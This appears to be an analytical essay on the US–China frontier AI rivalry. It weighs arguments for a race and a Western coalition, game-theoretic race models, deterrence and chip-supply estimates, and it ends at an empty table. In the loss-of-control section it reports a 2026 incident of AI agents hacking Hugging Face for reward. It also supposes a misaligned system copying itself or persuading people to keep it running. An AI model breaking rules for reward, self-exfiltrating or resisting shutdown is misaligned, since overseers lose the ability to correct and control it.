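# The United States and China as rivals in frontier AI: the evidence for a strategic contest and for a Western coalition

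## What the rivalry claim says and where it came from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and many American officials, executives and analysts describe the work as a zero-sum contest between the two countries. Officials in Washington cite this rivalry framing as grounds for limiting chip sales to China, speeding up permits for data centres, loosening the rules on AI companies at home and building an American-led alliance.

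The official version of the rivalry claim dates from July 2025, when the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*. It opens by claiming that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the full text in *Noteworthy* (2025).

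Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a much fuller case a year earlier in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that a country with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could run billions of automated scientists and engineers and use them to develop weapons, making decades of military progress in a few years. He compares such a lead to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours against an army at least as large as its own, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and would probably let the leading country find and disable a rival's nuclear forces.

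The Gulf War figures show what a technological gap of decades does on a battlefield. Aschenbrenner's further claim, that AI can open a gap like that within two years, is a forecast.

His other argument is about safety. Developers may need to pause for perhaps six months to make sure they can control what they have built, and he thinks they could do so with a two-year lead over China but would not dare with a two-month lead. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking out of it that no agreement would be stable. He therefore wants an alliance of democracies to get well ahead and then offer China a deal, in which China accepts rules against the spread of dangerous systems in exchange for non-interference and a share of the benefits. He also has a financial stake in the thesis. Soon after publishing it, he started a fund that invests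 mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

### The five premises

Neither Aschenbrenner nor the administration lists premises, but an argument that runs from AI progress to a Western bloc needs these five:

1. AI capability converts into large military and economic power.
2. Whoever leads can keep the advantage.
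3. China is trying to lead and is close.
4. The United States and its partners control inputs that can preserve the lead.
5. A coalition would hold the lead better than America alone, at an acceptable cost.

On premise 1, Aschenbrenner expects military dominance and, plausibly, economic growth of tens of percent a year. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) objects that people who argue this way go straight from the technology to power, skipping the many steps between software and results. Researchers can track those steps in procurement records and in figures on how many firms use AI and what they get from it, so evidence can narrow the dispute.

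Premise 2 turns a competition into a race with a finish. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lays out the reasoning of those who hold it. They argue that if AI systems come to do most AI research, the speed of progress will depend on how good each competitor's systems already are. The leader will then improve faster than the follower, and a gap of a few months will widen until nobody can close it. The leader will end up with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes the weaker claim that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

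Some advocates of an American lead do not count on it lasting. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel urges the United States to extend its advantage as far as it can, but notes that the American nuclear lead over the Soviet Union was very short-lived and gave way to decades of stalemate. He wants the lead because he thinks near-parity with an uncooperative China would lower standards on autonomous weapons, genetic engineering and the handling of catastrophic risks. This gives the United States a reason to compete hard every year, but no reason to expect the competition to end.

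Premise 3 makes two claims, that China is trying to lead and that it is close. The argument works only if China is close enough to be a threat but far enough behind that America has a lead worth protecting, and American officials stress one or the other depending on the occasion. In clips that open Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is second and "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warns that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In the same discussion, David Edelman, a former White House cyber diplomat, says estimates of the lead range from three months to eighteen. His colleague Kyle Chan doubts that China is trying to lead. American laboratories are fixated on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Chan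 describes China's leaders as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices.

In support of premise 4, the Action Plan points to chipmaking, where America and its close allies hold near-monopolies on many components and processes. Lewis denies that any chokepoint exists, because a rival can combine weaker chips or work around them in software. Aschenbrenner praises the export controls, but his view here is closer to Lewis's than to the administration's. He thinks China can probably make adequate chips and outpace America in building power stations, and he expects it to steal the algorithms unless American laboratories improve their security. He considers knowledge the input most worth guarding, and customs checks cannot stop it from leaving the country.

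Premise 5 appears in the plan as the aim of turning America's position into "an enduring global alliance", and Amodei has suggested a similar "entente" of democracies. The CNAS annotators like the aim but worry about its drawbacks. Vivek Chilukuri sees a tension between declaring that the United States seeks dominance and asking allies to build on its technology. Geoff Gertz adds that American trade policy has partners wondering whether they can trust the United States.

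Any one of these premises could be false even if the others are true. A reader who accepts 1 and 3 but thinks leads always erode could still want to slow China's military use of AI for a few years, but would have little reason to gamble on reaching superintelligence first. Someone who accepts everything except premise 4 has an argument for building faster or for negotiating, but not for chip controls.

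### Models, chips and the ways a lead leaks

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or more. Developers start with random weights and feed the model text and code. The model predicts the next fragment, and a program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of these predictions, the model has absorbed much of what the text contains. In a second stage, people or other programs score the model's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Amadori and colleagues count this second stage among the field's recent breakthroughs, along with scale and the newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer.

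All of it takes compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic in the first stage at six operations per parameter per fragment of text. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years for this job, and ten thousand such chips would need about 17 days. With chips a third as fast, the developer would need 52 days, or 30,000 chips to finish in the same 17 days. The larger number of chips would use three times the electricity if each drew as much power as before. A ban on the best chips therefore raises the price and training time of a model without preventing it. How much that hurts the developer depends on how many weaker chips it can get and how cheap its power is. Aschenbrenner estimated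 in 2024 that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip gave a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent from Nvidia, the leading American designer. He thought China could afford the difference but left open how many such chips it could make.

Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or access to them abroad. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States also claims authority over certain goods that foreign firms make outside its borders with American technology. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS considers such extraterritorial controls the hardest to enforce and the easiest to get around.

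Governments can stop goods at a border, at least in principle, but AI capability also spreads through open-weight models and distillation, which involve no shipment. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained weights, so that anyone can run or alter it. Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe, though most open-weight models are closer to the finished dish, because the training data and methods usually stay private. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the stronger model's ability, without its weights, for far less than that ability cost to create. Both channels bear on premise 2 because they help followers catch up, though neither by itself puts a follower ahead.

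### From Beijing's plan to Washington's

American fears of losing an AI race date from July 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) provides the text in English. The State Council wanted China's AI to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020 and some of it to lead the world by 2025. By 2030, China would be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wrote of building a first-mover advantage, so China's government also used the language of contest. It admitted that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips, and it wrote at length about growth, an ageing population and "social stability". American readers in technology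 and defence focused on the 2030 goal.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, delivered its final report. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, told Americans that their country "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They judged China an "AI peer" in many areas and a leader in some applications, and noted that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. Their tone was less absolute than that of later accounts of the rivalry. They wanted America to race together with its partners toward goals such as vaccines, and to win only the part of the competition that was sharpening the strategic rivalry with China.

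The commission had also asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. ChatGPT came out a month later, and according to Transformer, senior officials then adopted the ideas that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would keep the lead. (Transformer is critical of the rivalry framing. Its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research centres that Transformer credits with shaping the Biden policy.) In January 2025 the outgoing administration proposed worldwide rules on access to AI chips. The proposal angered allies, and Trump rescinded the rules.

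On January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Amodei both took R1 as confirmation of the race, but they used it to support different policies that they already favoured. Sacks said R1 proved that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump was right to scrap Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had hobbled American companies. Amodei defended export controls, arguing that companies in democracies must have better models than China's to prevail.

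The Action Plan followed in July, while Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### Arms race, technology race, long competition

Burgum's "arms race" is the phrase scholars like least. Lewis recalls two earlier cases, the naval rivalry before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the 1950s and 1960s. In both, governments bought weapons in response to each other's purchases, and anyone could see who was ahead by counting battleships or missiles. In AI, dozens of private firms compete for customers, and there is no agreed measure of who is ahead. The 2021 NSCAI report describes AI as a stack of talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration,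 and a country can lead in one layer while trailing in another.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds that even these scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, which spreads through the whole economy as electricity did. The distinction matters because each missile one side adds makes the other less safe, while a Chinese hospital can use AI to read scans faster without taking anything from an American one.

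Many of these scholars prefer "technology race", which conveys the urgency and the reward for finishing first without assuming that the prize is a weapon. They also accept that a real arms race in military AI could occur within the wider contest. Their objection does not rule out what Schmidt and Work feared, that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort".

A race of either kind needs a finish line. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked what the competitors were racing toward and observed that leading is not the same as winning. Six years later, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council made the same complaint about the Action Plan, saying it is hard to tell when anyone has won a race without knowing where it is going. The alternative is to speak of a long competition, in which positions shift over decades and depend largely on how well each country uses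 the technology. Lewis expects the country best at creating and absorbing technological change to do better economically, though this would not guarantee military strength.

Aschenbrenner's answer to all this is premise 2. If superintelligence lets whoever builds it first disarm everyone else, then a general-purpose technology becomes the most important weapon there is, and the race has a finishing line. Much of the disagreement over vocabulary is therefore about whether that will happen.

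### Two ideas of winning

People who expect that moment want to deny China the means of reaching it first. The Biden administration broadly took this approach, mainly by restricting China's access to chips, and Anthropic still favors it. On this view, it is worth delaying a Chinese training run by a month even if American firms lose sales in the process.

Other Americans want to win by diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use. David Sacks says victory means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", where the stack is everything from chips to applications. His colleague Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI is not near, the US has less to gain from denying China chips, and Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agrees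 that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

Diffusionists look to mobile networks as a precedent. Chilukuri notes that Huawei often beat Western suppliers to 4G and 5G contracts by bundling equipment with finance and support. The Action Plan proposes American "full-stack" packages in response, but it combines the two views. It calls for selling the whole stack to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance" and denying advanced compute to adversaries.

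Selling to friends and refusing to sell to China are compatible on paper, but the two aims conflict over what to sell China itself and over sales to friendly countries from which chips might leak. The conflict over sales to China had already begun when the plan appeared. The administration had just reversed its policy on controlling exports to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip, and Gertz reported that many allies were asking what the American strategy was.

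The two camps also read the same facts differently. In July 2025 Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote that Chinese open-weight models were more capable and more widely used than American ones. To someone who wants the world to use American technology, that is close to losing. Someone concerned with who builds superintelligence first would ask how far the best Chinese model, open or closed, trailed the best American one, and how many chips its developers had to train the next one.

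## What models of racing show

Aschenbrenner's case for getting to superintelligence first has three steps: AI speeds up AI research, a small lead grows into a large one, and the leader uses that lead to disarm its rivals. The leader gains a decisive strategic advantage only if all three hold. If any step fails, the countries still compete, but coming first is worth much less.

The first step has the most support. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI could speed up work on algorithms, chips and chip factories. They think coding agents' current work in AI engineering may be an early stage of this. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.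 These are opinions about something nobody has seen, and a shortage of physical resources could slow progress.

Fast progress alone doesn't widen a lead. Suppose AI capability in two countries doubles every 12 months and one country is three months ahead. The leader will always be 19% more capable. Now suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The leader again starts 19% ahead, but after 22.5 months it is nearly three times as capable as the follower, and five weeks later almost nine times, though it is still only three months ahead. Premise 2 requires this kind of acceleration, in which each improvement brings the next one sooner, and it also requires the gains to stay in one country.

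Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a country could pull away gradually, because knowledge would spread across borders and the losing side would see defeat coming in time to steal the technology or attack. They conclude that a decisive military advantage would require a sudden jump in capability, large enough to let the leader escape nuclear retaliation.

### Nuclear deterrents, theft and delay

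The political scientist James Fearon thinks almost nothing would let a country escape nuclear retaliation. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a state able to destroy a few of an attacker's cities stays dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. If AI could hack into the systems that control nuclear weapons, he says, governments could cut those systems off from outside networks. If it could design a perfect missile shield, a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance, along the routes that drug traffickers use. He seems to doubt that AI could catch every smuggler.

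Fearon also argues that even a superintelligence would face limits. It could not predict an attack plan that a general had picked by tossing coins in a private room. A disarming first strike would be harder still, because thousands of things must go right the first time and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. He claims only that the prospect does not justify panic, and accepts that AI might weaken some current deterrents and that the arms build-up to restore them would be costly and dangerous.

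Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. People speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair point about uncertainty, but it gives no reason to expect that a method exists. Fearon also answers that if we may credit AI with any imaginable power, racing for it makes no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. The burden of proof is on those who expect a disarming strike, since the attacker has to find nearly every warhead and the defender has to save only a few. Fearon's argument applies to nuclear-armed states, including China, and does not settle how much an AI lead would help against countries without nuclear weapons.

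Theft can also narrow the leader's advantage. Key information leaked from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and in a study of that period reviewed by Hatz, Toby Ord concludes that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would leave rival AI teams close behind. Today's AI companies are less well guarded. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in the Perry World House volume that hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google in 2024. A thief who gets a model's weights still needs chips to run it, so theft is more likely to shrink a lead than erase it.

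Turning an invention into something an army can use also takes time. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even the most brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything. The longer this takes, the more time the rival has to copy the idea or prepare against it.

These delays also make it hard to say at what point the race would end. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the first country to build it would not necessarily gain the most. The formal models of racing still assume a clear end.

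### A race in which safety costs speed

Governments that believe in the prize could behave dangerously even if it doesn't exist. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competitors would act on that belief. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

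In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The simplest version has n teams, none of which knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, d, raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost falls in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. There it now runs an extra risk, d, of disaster. Gain and cost balance when

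s = μ / (e × n)

and if this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero. Since the formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, merging four teams into two leaves the risk unchanged if enmity doubles. An alliance that pools its members' AI projects would therefore reduce the risk only if it lowered the product of enmity and the number of teams.

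Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about teams' capabilities raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give a risk of zero when nobody knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everyone knows everyone's. A team has a reason to skimp on safety if it knows it is weak or sees a rival just behind it. Adding teams also raises the risk in most versions of the model, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

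The model's result is not an argument against inspections, because the harmful information in it is about who is ahead, and its teams cannot make agreements. Real governments might be able to, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy would hinder the trust they would need.

### When hurrying pays

A common reason given for racing is "If we don't build it, China will." A philosophy teacher observes in the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* that this reasoning has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither defected. If the AI race is like this, a government that holds back alone is making a mistake.

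Whether it is like this depends on the stakes. At the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries that choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. (Donors to their work include Open Philanthropy, which also funded Transformer.) The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the added risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains a country

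(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

and costs it c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, they face a coordination game, in which each will be careful as long as it expects the other to be. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place 40 and x is 0.1. The gain is then 24, so a shared cost of 25 would make mutual care stable and a cost of 23 would not.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. With the same numbers and a cost of 14, accelerating gains a country 10 on balance, assuming each country picks one pace and keeps to it. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, mutual care is stable only if it earns each country over 10 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is one in ten, a little over 1 more is enough. Governments that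 expect AGI soon therefore have less reason to hold back. Care may not earn even the smaller amount, because a company that rushes a product out usually hopes to earn more in the meantime.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a series of such games to risks that accumulate, including misuse and loss of control, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

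### A worked example

An invented example with two countries puts enmity and risk together. Getting there first is worth 1 to a country, the rival getting there first is worth 1 − e, and loss of control is worth 0. If both are careful, the risk of losing control is 10%, and each is first half the time. If both hurry, the risk is 30% and the odds of being first are still even. If only one hurries, the risk is 20%, and that country is first 90% of the time. Each country's payoff is

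(1 − risk) × (chance of being first + chance of being second × (1 − e))

| | Risk of losing control | Payoff if e = 1 | Payoff if e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 10% | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Both hurry | 30% | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Hurrying alone | 20% | 0.72 | 0.784 |
| Careful alone | 20% | 0.08 | 0.656 |

When e = 1, each country does better by hurrying, whether its rival is careful (0.72 against 0.45) or hurries too (0.35 against 0.08). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both hurry and get 0.35 each, when they would each get 0.45 if both were careful. When e = 0.2, each does better by being careful, whether its rival is careful (0.81 against 0.784) or hurries (0.656 against 0.63). If the rival is careful, the better choice changes at e ≈ 0.27, where 0.9 × (1 − 0.5e) equals 0.8 × (1 − 0.1e). The threshold is the same if the rival hurries.

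The technology and the odds are the same in both columns. The only difference is how bad each country thinks the other's victory would be, and that decides whether they race. Someone who calls the race inevitable is therefore making a claim about enmity as well as technology. An official who says that losing to China would be as bad as any catastrophe has set e to 1, and will almost automatically favour hurrying.

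The example assumes that both governments know the risks, agree on them, have the same e and choose only once. The figures for risk matter as much as enmity. If each risk is a tenth as large (1%, 2% and 3%), hurrying becomes the better choice once e passes about 0.025, but both countries lose very little when both hurry. At e = 1, each gets 0.485 instead of 0.495. So people who think superintelligence will be easy to control will see a prisoner's dilemma at nearly every level of enmity, but have little reason to worry about it. People who think it will be hard to control have more reason to hold back and much more to fear from a rival that hurries.

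Suppose instead that a single hurrying country is enough to bring the full 30% risk, much as in the RAND model. A country can then no longer protect itself by being careful alone, so hurrying is always the better reply to a rival that hurries. But as long as e is below about 0.53, being careful is still the better reply to a careful rival. This matters for diplomacy because both countries would be careful if each could be confident that the other was doing the same.

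### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman think the real contest is of this last kind, which they call a trust dilemma. They grant the racers' own assumptions, that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that a race then threatens each country with war and loss of control of the AI. It also threatens the winner's political system, including American democracy if the United States wins, because whoever controls a system that can beat foreign armies has the same advantage over everyone at home. A rational government would therefore prefer mutual restraint to trying to win.

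In one illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. Inspections could miss a great deal and still give it that much confidence. But the threshold depends on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff is 9 instead of 2, the government needs to be more than 50% sure. Aschenbrenner thinks either side could gain enormously by breaking out of a treaty, so he would set the threshold higher still.

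In Katzke and Futerman's own example of a government that races, the decision depends heavily on how likely the rival is to build superintelligence. Suppose Washington believes that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which Washington considers as bad as losing control. A government that puts national survival first will build. If inspections could bring the 20% below 10%, the same government would abstain.

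Rendall and colleagues are optimistic about inspections because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which satellites can see, and would look unlike most civilian AI. They concede that both advantages could fade if developers learn to spread training across many sites or use far less compute. They expect that in the long run better algorithms will probably put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware. A treaty that relied on counting data centres might then last for years but would not be permanent.

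### War, sabotage and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues see defeat, war and loss of control as the dangers of a race. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. A government that starts a race to avoid coming second may create a contest and then lose it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now.

War could start in several ways. Faster weapons leave less time for decisions, and a state falling behind might hand its nuclear launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two governments might each enter a crisis believing it was ahead. A government that expected to lose its deterrent might also attack while it still could. Fearon's arguments only partly help here, because even a false belief that a first strike is coming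 can start a war.

Rendall and colleagues themselves give good reasons to doubt that a preventive attack would happen. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither China nor the United States is likely to attack a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. They are less doubtful if the rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Brundage adds that Cold War governments had years to develop doctrines and hotlines, while AI could change the strategic situation within weeks.

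Katzke and Futerman argue that an American crash programme would either let China steal the results and keep pace or, if it were secure enough to prevent theft, give China a reason to attack. Tighter security would also concentrate the work at fewer sites, making it easier to destroy. They see three ways out of this dilemma. China might not realise what is happening, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide the project, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down. Decisions by real governments are less clear-cut than this argument assumes. A Chinese leadership could know about superintelligence, doubt the strongest claims for it, and choose to build faster without attacking anyone.

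In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a policy based on the threat of attack. As Hatz summarises it, they adapt the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each side can attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, and knowing this deters both from seeking dominance through superintelligence.

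Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to identify what would have to change for the scheme to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large programme, and strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power.

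The nuclear comparison is also weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. A government relying on sabotage would have to act before superintelligence existed, based on a guess about what was happening inside a rival's computers. It could start a conflict over nothing by acting too early, or lose the race by acting too late. Seth Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, would instead have governments threaten retaliation against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, which would make threats of sabotage less credible.

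Brundage proposes that a coalition could threaten force against a state that broke defined safety standards, after audits and lesser penalties had failed. This would give the state a way to avoid attack, which it would not have if the coalition acted on an unexplained fear of falling behind. But someone would first have to negotiate the standards.

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the gravest danger. They cite investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. A far more capable system with the wrong goals could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. Racing would make this more likely by taking time and money away from safety research and by increasing secrecy between American and Chinese researchers. The incident shows that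 current systems can behave this way, but not how often a superintelligence would, so the risk figures in any model of racing are guesses.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner sees the same risk as a reason to race, because he thinks only a country well ahead could pause for safety without losing its lead. The race models give him some support. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to complete safety. To overtake a leader with a large lead, the second team would have to cut its own safety so far that winning would not be worth the risk. Hatz also reports a model by Stafford and colleagues in which competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

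The main objection follows from the same formula. A policy that doubles America's lead and also doubles the enmity between the two countries leaves the leader exactly as careful as before. Chip controls, secrecy and talk of dominance might increase both the lead and the enmity. The size of each effect is an empirical question, and the models don't include an estimate.

Theft may also keep the lead too short to use for safety work, if ideas leak as fast as Ord expects. He rejects plans that put off this work until just before the most powerful systems arrive. Rendall and colleagues question whether the US government would use a lead for safety. They say the Trump administration talks of dominance but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would have the right goals. They also think Aschenbrenner takes for granted that the United States could build superintelligence without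 provoking a preventive war, and could then either intimidate China into a safety regime or disarm and overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

A country's lead also doesn't belong to any one company. If American laboratories are a year ahead of China's but a month ahead of each other, the leading laboratory can pause for only a month before another American one catches up. They can use the rest of the year only if the government makes all of them pause or they agree to pause together. The argument for a comfortable lead is therefore incomplete without domestic rules, which many who favour racing oppose, arguing that they would slow America down.

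The argument still holds in a limited form. A year's lead is safer than a month's if enmity and security are the same in both cases and the government is willing to order a pause. People who want a treaty have some reason to agree, since negotiations also take time.

### What the models cannot establish

Every result above depends on its model's assumptions. The models show which beliefs are consistent with each other. For example, it is inconsistent to believe that superintelligence would give its owner total dominance and that rivals would do nothing about it. The models do not establish how likely superintelligence is, whether it would arrive suddenly, or what it could do to a submarine.

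The players in these models are also simpler than governments. Abraham and colleagues list some possibilities they left out: the country in second place might do better by copying, the two countries might value the prize differently, and each might be wrong about the other. Their model treats building AGI and spreading it through an economy as one prize, although the United States may care more about the first and China about the second. If so, the two countries could be pursuing different goals, and only one of them would be in the race the model describes.

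No one can look up the value of e either. Governments can change it, by accident or on purpose, so a modeller who fixes it in advance assumes the answer to much of the political argument.

Because so much is unknown, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than plan for victory. The aim is to avoid disaster however the technology develops. This approach is useful whether a lead lasts for decades or weeks. It would not satisfy someone who believes that a rival with superintelligence could defeat any defence. For that person, the most important evidence is how close the rival is and what resources it has for building AI.

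## Chips, electricity, data centres and money: what each side has

The United States has far more AI chips than China but far less spare electricity. Hardly anyone disputes either point. The debate is about how wide the chip gap is, how long it will last, and whether cheap power can make up for it. The answers matter for premise 4, about control of the inputs, and for the claim in premise 3 that China is close.

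### Where the 4% figure comes from

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027, according to Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Council on Foreign Relations published it in December 2025, after the Trump administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which McGuire opposed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay that calls for tighter export controls, repeats the figures. Such controls would slow the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic competes with.

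McGuire's unit is total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules. It is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and the multiplication cancels this out. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones, so its score is roughly 15,800 either way. McGuire then multiplied each chip's score by the number of chips he expected each company to make.

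McGuire's 4% and 2% come from a scenario in which Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. His median case halves all three production numbers, which gives Huawei under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic left out these assumptions, but they favour Huawei and so slightly weaken Anthropic's own argument.

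Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has since made its own estimate by working out how many chips Huawei could equip with memory. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power on paper, that is 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. By these estimates, Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, each nearly seven times as powerful on average, and Huawei's total computing power is 3.8% of Nvidia's. That figure reaches 6% at the extremes of Epoch's range.

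| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
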